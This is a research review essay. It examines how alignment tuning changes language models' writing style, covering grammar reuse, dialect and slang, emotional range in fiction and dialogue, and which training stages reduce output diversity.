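Shared grammar can be a misleading sign of uniformity. In *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, Eberstadt (2026) studied eight matched base and instruct pairs from the Llama and Gemma families, ranging from 1B to 70B parameters. Five of the pairs were no larger than 8B. Each model took over one speaker's part in short everyday dialogues, and Eberstadt counted how many grammatical rules from the other speaker's last turn appeared in the model's reply. One rule, for example, is that a noun phrase can consist of an article and a noun.

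The instruct version reused more rules than the base version in all eight pairs, with 1.56 times the odds of reusing any given rule. But the instruct models' replies also contained more grammatical structure, so this result doesn't show that alignment tuning makes a model copy its partner's grammar. A reply that uses twelve rules is likely to share more of them with almost any sentence than a reply that uses four. The instruct models' replies also overlapped more with turns from unrelated conversations.

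When Eberstadt held the number of different rules in a reply constant, the result reversed, and the instruct models' odds of reusing a rule were 0.60 times the base models'. Without this control, the base models were at or near the human level and the instruct models were above it. With it, the base models' odds were about 2 to 2.5 times those of people. Five of the instruct models exceeded people by a smaller margin, and the other three showed no detectable difference from people.

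The first figure measures the overlap in the replies as written, and the second measures how readily a model reuses grammar in replies of similar complexity. Neither is simply the correct one, because alignment tuning may itself be why the replies contain more structure. Sentence length could similarly affect Gude and colleagues' diversity scores. Short sentences and fragments contain constructions that are rare in long sentences, so some of the lost variety in grammar may come from the change in length.

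### What base models already do

A more direct challenge comes from Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, who argues that alignment tuning isn't the cause of the "AI voice" at all. The results cover 13 models, ten of them between 410 million and 8B parameters. Each wrote 1,000 texts, in which Mahapatra counted 24 features, including headers, bullet points, semicolons and phrases such as "delve into". The amplification ratio for a feature $f$ is

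$$\mathrm{AR}(f) = \frac{P_M(f)}{P_C(f)}$$

where $P_M$ is the feature's rate in the model's texts and $P_C$ is its rate in 100,000 documents from a training corpus. A ratio of 1 means that the model uses the feature exactly as often as the corpus does. The base models were off by more than 10% on 15 to 20 of the 24 features, and the open instruct models on 18 to 22. Mahapatra compared four pairs:

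| Model | Average ratio, base | Average ratio, instruct | Instruct divided by base |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | 12.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | 0.9 |

None of these differences is statistically significant (p-values range from 0.26 to 0.89). Mahapatra attributes the divergence to "context shift". A training corpus contains everything from code to forum posts, but people mostly ask chatbots for explanations, and explanatory texts have more headings and lists than the average document. Once these features appear, they also tend to continue, because a model that has written "1." is likely to write "2."

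This plausibly explains why base models diverge. It is also a good reason to distrust any comparison between a chatbot's answers and human writing in general. All 15 prompts in the study asked for expository essays on subjects such as remote work or renewable energy. People writing those essays would also diverge from the corpus, and the study has no human essays on the same prompts. Reinhart and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each model-written continuation with the rest of the original human text.

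The case against an effect of alignment tuning is weaker. The average ratio rose in three of the four pairs, and a large p-value doesn't rule out an effect, particularly when a few extreme values dominate the averages. Headers account for more than four fifths of OLMo 2 1B Instruct's average. Its ratio for headers is 2,097 because Dolma, the corpus used for the OLMo models, contains almost none. Headers are about 800 times as common in the Pile, the corpus used for the other models, so the same OLMo texts would have a ratio of about 2.6 if measured against it. The Mistral pair is also mismatched, comparing version 0.3 of the base model with version 0.2 of the instruct model.

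An average ratio near 1 doesn't guarantee good writing, because overused and missing features can cancel out. Mahapatra trained a 410M model with a strong reward for less predictable output, and its average ratio was 0.78, compared with 8.2 for GPT-4o Mini. But the training also raised the model's perplexity from 48 to 787, which means it became far worse at predicting ordinary text.

Even taken at face value, the ratios don't show that alignment tuning caused all of the divergence. On a logarithmic scale, the base models for OLMo, Llama 3.2 and Mistral already had roughly half of their instruct models' divergence, and the base model for Llama 3.1 8B had all of it. That base model used "delve into" 178 times as often as the corpus did, the highest ratio of any model tested. It may have picked up the phrase from chatbot text in its training data, in which case the alignment tuning of other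 models is still part of the cause. The essay prompts could also have raised the frequency.

Layout and punctuation seem to depend on the developer. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) compares essays on ten topics by the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base model used 28 markdown features and four em dashes, while the instruct model used five markdown features and no em dashes. The sample is small, but the result fits Mahapatra's finding that this was the only pair whose average ratio fell. OpenAI's tuned models, by contrast, used up to 14 em dashes per 1,000 words.

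### How far the default has moved

The best evidence that alignment tuning changes a model's default style is that instruct models write dense, noun-heavy prose even when given 500 words of a podcast to continue, while their base models don't. The instruct models use several times as many participial clauses and up to twice as many nominalizations, in 8B models as well as much larger ones. Context shift doesn't explain this difference, though it does explain why a model asked for an essay uses headings and "in conclusion". The evidence that tuning removes short sentences and makes texts more alike is weaker, because length and prompts explain an unknown part of it. Layout and punctuation don't change in a common direction.

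Prompts can also easily change the default style. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that neutral prompts produce prose about as formal as prompts for news or school do, while prompts for Reddit posts and vlogs produce five to ten times as many contractions. In *Represented but misread*, current models told to sound like a private group chat used a more verb-heavy style and a more varied vocabulary than students did in their real chats.

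## What happens to dialect and slang?

A dialect has its own grammar, unlike contractions or short sentences, which anyone writing English can use. In African American English (AAE), "he be walking to school" means that he regularly walks to school, and "she fun" omits a verb that standard American English requires. A model may understand such sentences but never write them, and a reward model may score them higher or lower than their standard equivalents during training. Most research on dialect concerns understanding or scoring, but a loss of stylistic range would show up in what models write.

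### Understanding without writing

Models understand African American English (AAE) fairly well, though not as well as standard English. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave the same reasoning problems in both varieties to six open instruct models with 8B to 70B parameters and two OpenAI models. All eight did worse on the AAE versions. With step-by-step reasoning, accuracy was 55.9% in standard English and 50.2% in AAE for Llama 3 8B, and 81.1% and 79.6% for Qwen 3 8B.

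Models lag further behind in writing dialect than in understanding it. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) tested models on 100 excerpts from interviews with speakers of African American English (AAE). It first asked them to detect five features of AAE grammar, then to write the next turn of the conversation, using a prompt that didn't mention dialect. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model of undisclosed size, detected 98% of the features when it reasoned before answering. But only 5.0% of the turns it wrote contained any of the five, compared with 14% of the real speakers' turns. Gemini's share was 7.1% without reasoning, and GPT-4.1 mini's was 7.5%. The human figure comes from only 100 turns, and the models received a standard English summary of what to say, which may have influenced their grammar.

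*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports a similar preference in six instruct models of 14B to 70B. After the first part of an AAE tweet, a standard continuation was more predictable than the AAE one for all six models. However, another language model had written the standard versions, and machine-written text tends to be easy to predict. When the models had to choose between the two continuations, Gemma 3 27B picked the AAE one 63% of the time. Neither study included base models, so the preference could come from pretraining.

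### How reward models score dialect

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) tested 17 reward models, most with around 7B or 8B parameters. It used a set of rules to translate 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, from what it calls White Mainstream English into AAE, which it calls African American Language. On average, the models picked the better answer 4 percentage points less often in AAE. One model scored a refusal higher when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but scored an answer that gave a PIN higher when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

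All 17 reward models also scored the standard English version of an answer higher than its AAE translation. Awkward translations may partly explain this, because the result didn't hold for text written by people. On 2,365 human-written pairs, mostly tweets, nine models scored AAE higher, six scored standard English higher and two showed no clear difference. But these texts had no prompts, which is unusual for reward model input, so neither test is decisive.

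Mire and colleagues then tested whether reward models give higher scores to replies in the user's own variety of English. When the prompt was in AAE, all 17 models scored standard English replies above AAE replies, with effect sizes from 0.34 to 0.85. This test also relied on the rule-based translations.

Yang measured something different, the effect of the prompt's dialect on the score of an unchanged answer. The reward gap is

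$$\Delta r = r(x_{\text{standard}}, y) - r(x_{\text{AAE}}, y)$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $x$ is the same problem in each variety, and $y$ is the correct answer. For an 8B reward model that the company Skywork built on Qwen 3, the average gap was +0.48. If that model gave an answer a score of 2.00 after the standard prompt, it would typically give the same answer about 1.52 after the AAE prompt.

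The gap differed between two other reward models, which the Allen Institute for AI built from the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The first scored answers lower after AAE prompts (a gap of +0.41), while the second scored them higher (−0.19). The gap also depended on the task. Across all ten reward models in the study, which ranged from 3B to 70B parameters, it averaged +0.43 for programming problems and −0.14 for planning problems. These effects are small relative to the variation between problems.

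This kind of reward gap wouldn't necessarily make a model write less dialect. Preference tuning generally compares answers to the same prompt. If every answer to an AAE prompt loses 0.48 points, their ranking stays the same, so the penalty doesn't push the model toward standard English. Mire and colleagues' test of replies is more relevant because it compares two answers to one prompt.

### From a biased score to a standard reply

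A biased reward model could reduce dialect in a model's output as follows:

1. The base model learns to write some dialect in pretraining.
2. During tuning, it writes several answers to an AAE prompt, and some of them contain dialect.
3. The reward model gives the standard answers higher scores.
4. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so dialect becomes rarer.

Mire and colleagues found support for the claim about scores, at least for translated text. But they didn't train a language model on those scores to see whether it wrote less dialect, and Yang didn't train any models.

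It is also unclear how much dialect base models write. If they rarely answer in dialect, the reward model has little of it to penalise. Yang found that nine base models of 1B to 12B parameters predicted AAE problems worse than the same problems in standard English. Loss was on average 0.56 per token higher on the AAE versions, which makes perplexity about 1.75 times as high.

*Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) compares base and tuned versions of OLMo 2 7B by scoring how far their replies take on features of the user's writing. For informal writing, the score fell from 0.413 in the base model to 0.009 after DPO. The tuned model still adapted to formal requests, scoring 0.141. For AAE grammar, the base model scored only 0.022 even when continuing the user's text, so tuning had little AAE matching to remove.

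The base model already matched prestigious varieties more than stigmatised ones, so tuning lowered the scores but didn't create that ranking. The paper reports that the tuned model can still produce dialect features. *DiaLLM* (2026), a project to adapt models to English dialects, first continues pretraining on dialect text, on the assumption that later training can't bring out dialect that the weights don't already contain.

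The OLMo comparison covers supervised fine-tuning and DPO, which doesn't use a separate reward model, so the comparison doesn't test a reward model's effect. The preference pairs used in DPO could still contain the same bias.

A second direct comparison, in Arabic, had less uniform results. *AL-QASIDA* (Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues, 2024) prompted models in eight national dialects and measured how likely each reply was to be in the right dialect. The base versions of Command-R and Command-R+, both much larger than 9B, kept to the user's dialect better than the tuned versions. With Llama 3.1, both versions did well, so tuning evidently doesn't always suppress dialect.

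When models failed to write in dialect, they mostly replied in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety that people learn at school. One of the researchers needed 14 turns to get ChatGPT to use Egyptian Arabic. But a few examples in the prompt helped, and the dialect that models did write was fluent. It seems much more likely that their default changed than that they lost the ability to write dialect.

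Deployed chatbots also treat dialects differently. *Answering in the User's Variety* gives five of them scores of at most 0.009 for AAE, but between 0.116 and 0.502 for Nigerian Pidgin. A tuned model can therefore answer in a user's non-standard variety.

### Slang that people wouldn't use

A model can produce plenty of slang and still sound unlike people. Wu and Sun (2025), in *How do Language Models Generate Slang*, compared 9,115 entries from the Online Slang Dictionary with slang generated by GPT-4o and the 8B instruct version of Llama 3. People's slang was split fairly evenly between new words and new meanings for existing words, but the models mostly coined new ones. The prompts asked for novel slang, which may have encouraged the models to invent words.

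Human slang was often about sex or money, or included profanity, whereas GPT-4o's definitions featured words such as "excitement", "playful" and "laughter". Wu and Sun suggest that RLHF may have steered the models away from offensive subjects. They didn't test base models, so this remains a hypothesis.

They also fine-tuned Llama with LoRA on sets of 1,000 slang examples, each set taken from either the dictionary or GPT-4o. The table shows the average number of meaningful parts in each invented word, and how far a reused word's slang meaning is from its ordinary meanings. The GPT-4o figures are for slang whose meanings the model generated itself.

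| Source of slang | Parts per invented word | Average distance for reused words | Standard deviation of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.03 | 1.14 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 2.63 | 1.23 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.70 | 1.22 | 0.12 |
| Llama fine-tuned on human slang | 1.81 | 1.26 | 0.11 |
| Llama fine-tuned on GPT-4o slang | 2.04 | 1.25 | 0.10 |

When the models reused existing words as slang, the new meanings were on average further from the ordinary ones than in human slang, but the distance varied only about half as much from word to word. Fine-tuning on human slang moved Llama's average distance further from the human average and slightly reduced the variation.

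Training on GPT-4o's slang brought the complexity of Llama's invented words almost exactly to the human average, but probably by coincidence. Llama's words were originally simpler than human ones and GPT-4o's were more complex, so partly imitating GPT-4o put Llama in between.

Fine-tuning also didn't teach Llama much about existing slang. Its accuracy at choosing the right slang word for a sentence was 89.1% before fine-tuning and 88.2% after fine-tuning on human examples. The definitions it wrote became somewhat closer to the dictionary's, but Wu and Sun attribute this mainly to Llama learning the style of dictionary entries.

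### An internal direction for informal writing

If an instruct model rarely writes casually, researchers can check whether it still can by changing its internal activity. Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, did this with the instruct version of Gemma 2 9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They looked for features that were active more often when a word such as "sick" was slang for "excellent" than when it was literal.

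At one layer of the model, ten features ranked among the top 100 for this difference in English, Hebrew and Russian alike. When the team shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times, no more than seven features ever did so. They then averaged the directions of the ten features into a vector $v$ and added it to the model's internal state $h$ as it wrote:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Positive values of the steering strength $\alpha$ made the text more informal, and negative values made it more formal. Given the opening "Yo, that party was...", the model continued with "a lot of fun. I met some interesting people" when steered towards formality and "LIT last night!" when steered towards informality. Steering worked in nine languages, including six that the team hadn't used to find the features. GPT-4o mini rated the formality, and its ratings agreed moderately with people's (a correlation of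 0.62). The correlation between $\alpha$ and formality ranged from −0.33 in Georgian to −0.51 in Japanese.

This shows that some ability to write informally survives alignment tuning in a 9B model. The added vector contains no slang or example sentences, so the casual wording must come from what the model had already learned. But Kialy and colleagues didn't steer the base model, so their results can't show how much of this ability tuning removed. The results also don't show that dialect survives, since a model can write "LIT" without being able to use "be" as AAE speakers do.

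### When more dialect is worse

More dialect isn't always better, because a model that imitates a dialect can caricature its speakers. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 27B and GPT-4o mini tended to use too little African American English grammar, yet their text still contained stereotypes about African Americans' upbringing, presented in very positive terms.

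Asking for dialect may make this worse. De Timmerman and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Fleisig and colleagues in which telling a model to match the user's dialect increased stereotyping. They also cite Finch and colleagues (2025), who found that AAE speakers rated chatbots lower the more AAE features the chatbots used. Ranking those chatbots by their number of dialect features would have reversed the speakers' ranking.

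Steering can make a model's dialect more convincing and less of a caricature. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, the researchers steered models with a vector based on the difference between AAE and standard text. Three native speakers from the research team then compared steered and unsteered continuations of 200 AAE texts, without knowing which was which. They judged the steered version the better match for the dialect in 73.0% of comparisons and the unsteered one in 9.8%. They flagged 5.1% of the steered continuations as exaggerated, compared with 35.2% of the unsteered ones.

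Whether a chatbot should use dialect unasked is a separate question. The same paper cites research in which Black users wanted to choose when a model uses AAE. De Timmerman and colleagues object that making speakers ask for it puts the burden on people these systems already serve poorly. The answer may also depend on whose words the model is writing. If it continues or edits an AAE speaker's message in standard English, it replaces that person's voice, which it doesn't do when it writes its own reply.

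## Do aligned models lose strong emotion?

A model could express strong emotion without using slang, but instruct models often seem to tone down emotion too. Xu, Zhu and colleagues found that instruct models' posts about climate change contained less negative emotion than people's posts. Only a comparison with base models can show whether alignment tuning is responsible, and the most detailed such comparison uses fiction.

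### Continuing human stories

Li and colleagues tested OLMo 32B as a base model, after SFT, after DPO and after RLVR, the final stage, which produces the instruct model. Each version continued 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 from Tell Me a Story, a collection written in workshops by recruited writers, and 100 from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish. The team cut each story at four points between 40% and 90% of the way through, sampled five continuations from each point, and compared them with the author's ending.

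A classifier labeled each sentence with one of 28 emotions, and the team grouped the emotions into families. "Conflict" covers anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust. "Surprise" also includes curiosity, confusion and realization. The table shows the percentage of sentences in each family for the *New Yorker* stories.

| Emotion | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20.0 | 46.7 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 7.7 |
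| Surprise | 21.0 | 32.5 | 26.0 | 13.6 | 13.0 |
| Fear | 8.0 | 2.1 | 8.6 | 10.2 | 10.3 |
| Sadness | 8.6 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 11.0 | 10.9 |
| Warmth | 6.4 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Neutral | 28.7 | 13.2 | 35.0 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

The finished model wrote far fewer conflict sentences than the base model, and less than half as many as the human authors. Neutral sentences more than tripled. But sadness and warmth stayed fairly stable after SFT, and both were more common in the finished model than in the base model. Fear and sadness ended slightly above the human level.

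On test sentences, the classifier chose the right one of four broad categories 66% of the time, and it missed nearly half of the conflict and surprise. Li and colleagues argue that these errors affect human and model text alike, so they would shrink real differences instead of creating false ones. That is plausible for the tuned model, whose prose is conventional, but less certain for the base model. The team also didn't test the stories on readers, so we don't know whether people would find the tuned model's stories flatter, or whether they would mind.

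### Is tuning just good editing?

Li and colleagues reject the explanation that tuning improves the base model's writing by cutting excess, partly because the finished model overshoots, ending further from human text than the base model on all three main measures (conflict, surprise and neutral).

Their own figures don't support the claim about distance. This table shows how many percentage points each measure was above or below the human level, first in the base model and then in the finished one.

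| Measure | *The New Yorker* | Tell Me a Story | StoryStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | +26.7 → −12.3 | +1.0 → −5.3 | −0.2 → −4.7 |
| Surprise | +11.5 → −8.0 | +17.5 → −1.6 | +10.4 → −1.2 |
| Neutral | −15.5 → +16.4 | −7.4 → +4.0 | −4.3 → +0.2 |

On the *New Yorker* stories, conflict and surprise crossed the human level but ended closer to it than they began, while neutral ended about as far away as it began. In the other two collections, surprise and neutral ended closer to the human level, and conflict ended further away. The finished model was closer to the human level in six of the nine comparisons.

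The second reason is that *The New Yorker* is professionally edited, and tuning moves the model furthest from that magazine, though only in style and not in emotion. The distance from the human *New Yorker* style (MMD²) rose from 0.25 to 0.52, while the variance across stories fell from 6 times the human level to about half the human level. Conflict and surprise together went from 38 points above the magazine's level in the base model to 20 points below it in the finished one, which is a smaller gap. In the other two collections, the distance in style also fell, from 0.088 to 0.018 for Tell Me a Story and from 0.024 to 0.018 for StoryStar.

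The editing explanation is therefore only partly right. Tuning did correct an excess of emotion, but it reduced conflict below the magazine's level of 20%. The explanation fits best after SFT, when the model's combined share of conflict and surprise was 36.6%, close to the human 41.0%, although it already had too little conflict and too much surprise. DPO then reduced the combined share to 22.0%.

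The base model may also have been less overwrought than it looks. Li and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.2, which makes unlikely words more common, and the base model's sentences on the *New Yorker* stories averaged at least 40 words, compared with about 16 for the human authors. Each sentence gets only one label, so a long one has more chances to contain something that the classifier labels as anger. The base model's combined share of conflict and surprise was 79% on the *New Yorker* stories, 45% on Tell Me a Story, where its sentences averaged about 29 words, and 33% on StoryStar, where they averaged about 23. Three collections are too few to show that sentence length explains the difference, particularly as the human stories differ in emotion too. But when Li and colleagues checked for the effect of length, they adjusted only for the number of sentences, not for the number of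 words in each.

The comparison between the finished model and people is more reliable, because both wrote sentences of about the same length on the *New Yorker* stories. The difference in prompts doesn't affect the emotion results much either. When the team gave the base model the same written instruction as the tuned versions, its combined share on those stories fell only from 79% to 69% and barely changed on the others.

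### Even rhythm and a single style

Tuning also made the jumps in meaning between sentences more uniform. Li and colleagues' measure of how much these jumps vary fell from 0.096 for the base model to 0.089 after SFT and 0.081 after DPO and RLVR, compared with 0.104 for human *New Yorker* stories. The finished model's average jump was slightly larger than the human one, so it didn't stay on one subject for longer.

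One example from Li and colleagues is a story about snorkelling. In the human version, the narrator is floating peacefully and wishing the moment would last when a bell on the boat clangs for lunch. The finished model's version steadily builds suspense around a shadow on the seabed. The team describes the general difference as splicing versus bridging, meaning that people cut abruptly from one thing to another while the model writes a transition.

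Much of the fall in style variance came from the base model's short texts and from the prompt. Another test measured the variance among five continuations that a model wrote from the same opening. This variance was 0.83 times the base model's after SFT and 0.37 times after DPO. The SFT and DPO versions had the same instruction and wrote texts of similar length, so the drop between them is good evidence that tuning narrowed the model's output.

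The finished model also hardly adapted its writing to the source story, although it was instructed to maintain the story's tone, style and voice. The human collections differed by as much as 0.61 in style (MMD²), but the model's continuations of them differed by at most 0.01. The gap between the most and least emotional collections shrank from 17.8 points to 3.3 in the model's continuations. This uniformity is more relevant to stylistic range than the average level of emotion is, because a writer with a wide range would have written differently for each collection.

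### Other models don't overshoot

Li and colleagues also compared base and instruct versions from three other families. The table gives the combined percentage of conflict and surprise before and after tuning. The human figures vary because the team didn't test every model on the same stories.

| Writer | *The New Yorker* | Tell Me a Story | StoryStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 33–41 | 25–27 | 23 |
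| Llama 3.1 8B | 68 → 35 | 58 → 56 | 57 → 56 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 55 → 33 | 48 → 28 | 47 → 25 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 68 → 39 | 44 → 29 | 30 → 29 |
| OLMo 32B | 79 → 21 | 45 → 20 | 33 → 17 |

The share fell in every case, but only OLMo ended well below the human level. The other instruct models ended within about two points of it or above it. A normal total could still combine too little conflict with too much surprise, since the team didn't report the two separately for these families. Even so, OLMo's fiction may look muted because its particular tuning made the share drop so far below the human level.

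Llama 3.1 8B, the only small model, fits the idea of muted emotion least well. Its instruct version matched people's share of conflict and surprise on the *New Yorker* stories but had more than twice their share on the other two collections, where tuning had almost no effect. Tuning didn't reduce its variance in style, which stayed at about 0.4 times the human level on the *New Yorker* stories and rose on the others, from 0.75 to 1.35 and from 0.54 to 0.66. Only its rhythm became clearly more even, in all three collections.

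### When tuning adds distress

Alignment tuning can also make a model more emotional. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, gave models tasks such as impossible number puzzles and repeatedly told them their answers were wrong. A language model then scored the replies from 0 (no negative emotion) to 10 (a breakdown). In eight-turn conversations, Gemma 3 27B scored 5 or more over 70% of the time. Models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families did so less than 1% of the time. One of Gemma's replies included "I am EXTREMELY frustrated with this", and others deteriorated into capital letters and crying emojis.

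To find out where this came from, the researchers compared base and instruct versions of Gemma 27B, Qwen 32B and OLMo 32B. Base models don't reliably answer in a chat, so the researchers wrote the beginning of each reply and let the models continue it. The three base models expressed similar amounts of distress, and none averaged above 1.5 on the puzzles.

Instruct tuning increased distress in Gemma and reduced it in Qwen and OLMo. When the reply began neutrally, Gemma's instruct version continued it with strong distress 6% of the time, compared with 2% for its base version and 0% for the other two instruct models. The openings were paraphrases of Gemma's own replies, which could have favoured Gemma slightly. The study included no models below 12B.

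The OLMo results agree with those from fiction, and both studies used the same base and finished models. The instruct version of Gemma 3 12B, however, put less conflict and surprise into stories than its base version did, but also broke down in the puzzle test, reaching a score of 9. The emotion a model gives its characters and the emotion it expresses as the assistant can evidently change in different directions, so a test of one is poor evidence about the other.

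Soligo and colleagues then removed most of Gemma's distress by using DPO on only 280 pairs of puzzle replies, each with a calm reply marked as better than a frustrated one. The share of replies that scored 5 or more fell from 35% to 0.3% across all the tests, including those without puzzles. Two thirds of the rejected replies had scored only 3, so a mild preference for calm was enough to remove extreme distress. A developer could easily do the same by accident if the people or models choosing the better answers tend to prefer composed ones.

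SFT on 650 calm replies didn't work, and one version made matters slightly worse. It also made the replies much longer, which may have left more room for emotion.

DPO training changed how readily the model became distressed, but the model could still express despair. When the researchers made it continue a reply that was already extremely distressed, 38% of its continuations scored 5 or more, about the same as for the base model. The researchers also found weaker signs of negative emotion in the DPO model's internal activity, so the change wasn't limited to its wording.

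Dhoot and Shah repeated the test on Gemma 4 in *failing to ragebait the new gemma* and found much less frustration than in Gemma 3. When they inserted frustrated replies into the conversation, Gemma 3's later replies stayed frustrated, while Gemma 4's became calmer. They don't know what caused the difference.

### Emotion inside the model

*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) compares the base and instruct versions of three small models and reports no loss of separation between their internal representations of different emotions. If tuning had erased the models' knowledge of emotion, these representations should have become harder to tell apart. On a score where lower means better separated, Llama 3.2 3B went from 0.633 in the base version to 0.441 in the instruct version while generating text. Llama 3.1 8B improved slightly, from 0.531 to 0.493,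 and Mistral 7B barely changed.

Tuning can still change which emotions are active. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model of undisclosed size, write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They used the model's internal activity to find a direction for each emotion, and adding some of these directions to that activity changed the model's stated preferences. According to The Decoder, they also found that alignment tuning had strengthened "broody", "gloomy" and "reflective" and weakened intense emotions such as "enthusiastic" and "exasperated". This resembles the OLMo stories, in which tuning reduced sadness much less than anger.

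### What prompting can restore

A very short prompt can change how emotional a model sounds. In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025), which studied models including Qwen3 4B, the default replies had a professional tone with little negative emotion. With the system prompt "You are very emotional", the replies changed greatly, but they mostly became sad or sympathetic, even when the user's message wasn't sad.

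Prompted emotion can also fade. *Don't Get Too Excited* (2025) describes conversations between a character in a very unpleasant mood and one in a very pleasant mood. With Llama 3.2, the unhappy character soon cheered up to match the other. With Llama 3, the two moods stayed apart until near the end.

One solution is to renew the instruction at every turn. Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *EmoPatient*, did this with simulated cancer patients, so that doctors could practise giving bad news. They based 20 patients on real medical records and tested three set-ups:

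- a description of the patient
- the same description with a fixed prompt about likely emotional reactions
- a "director", a second copy of the model that read the conversation and told the patient how intense and how composed to be in the next reply

GPT-5-mini scored each 15-turn conversation from 1 (emotion absent) to 5 (emotion dominant). These are the scores for the instruct version of Qwen 2.5 7B, the only small model in the main comparison.

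| Emotion | Description only | Fixed emotion prompt | Director |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shock | 1.92 | 2.72 | 4.65 |
| Fear | 3.32 | 3.55 | 3.82 |
| Breakdown | 1.05 | 2.32 | 3.55 |
| Ambivalence | 1.35 | 1.40 | 1.65 |

With only a description, the 7B model playing the patient almost never broke down. It did so more often with the director, without any training, so it could evidently already write such replies. When all four models used the director, the 7B model scored higher for shock than the three larger commercial models, which scored between 3.70 and 4.27.

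The scale measures how strong an emotion is, not how realistic the patient is, so a patient who is stunned for an entire conversation could score high and still be a caricature. The director's instructions also closely match the scoring guide. Both illustrate the highest level with a patient saying "I'm terrified" or "I'm so terrified", so the scores partly measure how well the model follows instructions. Wu and colleagues didn't ask palliative care clinicians to judge the conversations, but they name this as the next step.

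Ambivalence, such as feeling hopeful and hopeless at once, barely changed in the 7B model. GPT-4o mini scored 3.35 on it with the description alone, twice the 7B model's score with the director. Wu and colleagues couldn't reliably evaluate the other small open models they tried, because these repeated nearly the same phrases from turn to turn regardless of the director's instructions.

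## Which part of training narrows the style, and why?

Alignment tuning has several stages, and any of them could narrow a model's output. How to restore a lost style depends on which stage caused the loss. If the model narrowed because it imitated examples that all sound alike, training on more varied examples should help. If the rewards used in later stages caused the narrowing, more varied examples will do little good as long as developers apply the same rewards afterwards.

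### One base model, three routes

Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity at each stage for Olmo 3 7B. Their 13 models include one base model and 12 descendants, which developers trained by three routes:

- **Think** models learn to reason at length before answering. They go through SFT on about 2.3 million examples that only two other models wrote, then DPO, then reinforcement learning.
- **Instruct** models go through the same three stages but answer directly, and their SFT examples come from a wider range of sources.
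- **RL-Zero** models skip SFT and DPO and go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

Each model answered every prompt 16 times, across 15 tasks that included maths, code, summaries and stories. The table shows how much each training stage changed the diversity of meaning among those answers, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
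|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

On the Think route, nearly all the loss of diversity came from SFT, which left little for DPO to remove. On the Instruct route, DPO removed much more. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, because a model that imitates two teachers learns fewer ways to answer than one that imitates many.

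The data isn't the only difference, though. Instruct SFT started from the Think model after its own SFT, rather than from the base model. At that point the Think model had only 38% of the base model's diversity, and training on the broader examples raised this to 62%. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore restored a good part of a 7B model's variety. This gives some hope that domain fine-tuning can restore a voice, although the study measured diversity of meaning, not style.

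The team also checked whether the Think models' answers were similar only because the models reasoned first. They inserted an empty block of reasoning, which made the models answer immediately. Accuracy fell by 8% to 32% on the tasks with checkable answers, but diversity hardly changed. The largest gain was in stories, where the models regained about a seventh of the diversity that training had removed.

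Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss of variety is in the weights and that changes made when the model answers can't fix it alone. Their test rules out the reasoning step as the cause, but it removed only one feature of the format, and they didn't try prompts designed to restore variety.

Some of the lost diversity was also undesirable because it came from wrong answers. When the team compared only correct answers, less than 10% of the drop remained on one coding test, compared with 57% to 64% for maths and 83% for instructions with strict format rules.

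GPT-4.1 mini rated the final Think and Instruct models' stories better than the base model's more than 97% of the time, even though their diversity had fallen by 63%. RL-Zero models kept almost all of the base model's diversity in stories but won only about half of the comparisons. Going back to the base model would therefore restore the variety but make the stories considerably worse.

### Other models narrow at other stages

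Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, used a different measure, the branching factor. It is roughly the number of next tokens a model is choosing among as it writes:

$$B = \exp\left(\frac{H(Y_{1:N} \mid x)}{N}\right)$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the model's possible answers to prompt $x$, and $N$ is their length in tokens. Like perplexity, the branching factor is expressed as a number of equally likely options, but it measures the model's own output rather than its fit to human text.

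When OLMo 2 7B wrote stories, SFT reduced the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO reduced it by 20.5%. In the 13B version, DPO reduced it more than SFT did, by 25.6% compared with 14.9%. In another family of models, from an open-source RLHF project, SFT reduced the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35. Further training with either DPO or PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, reduced it to 2.17.

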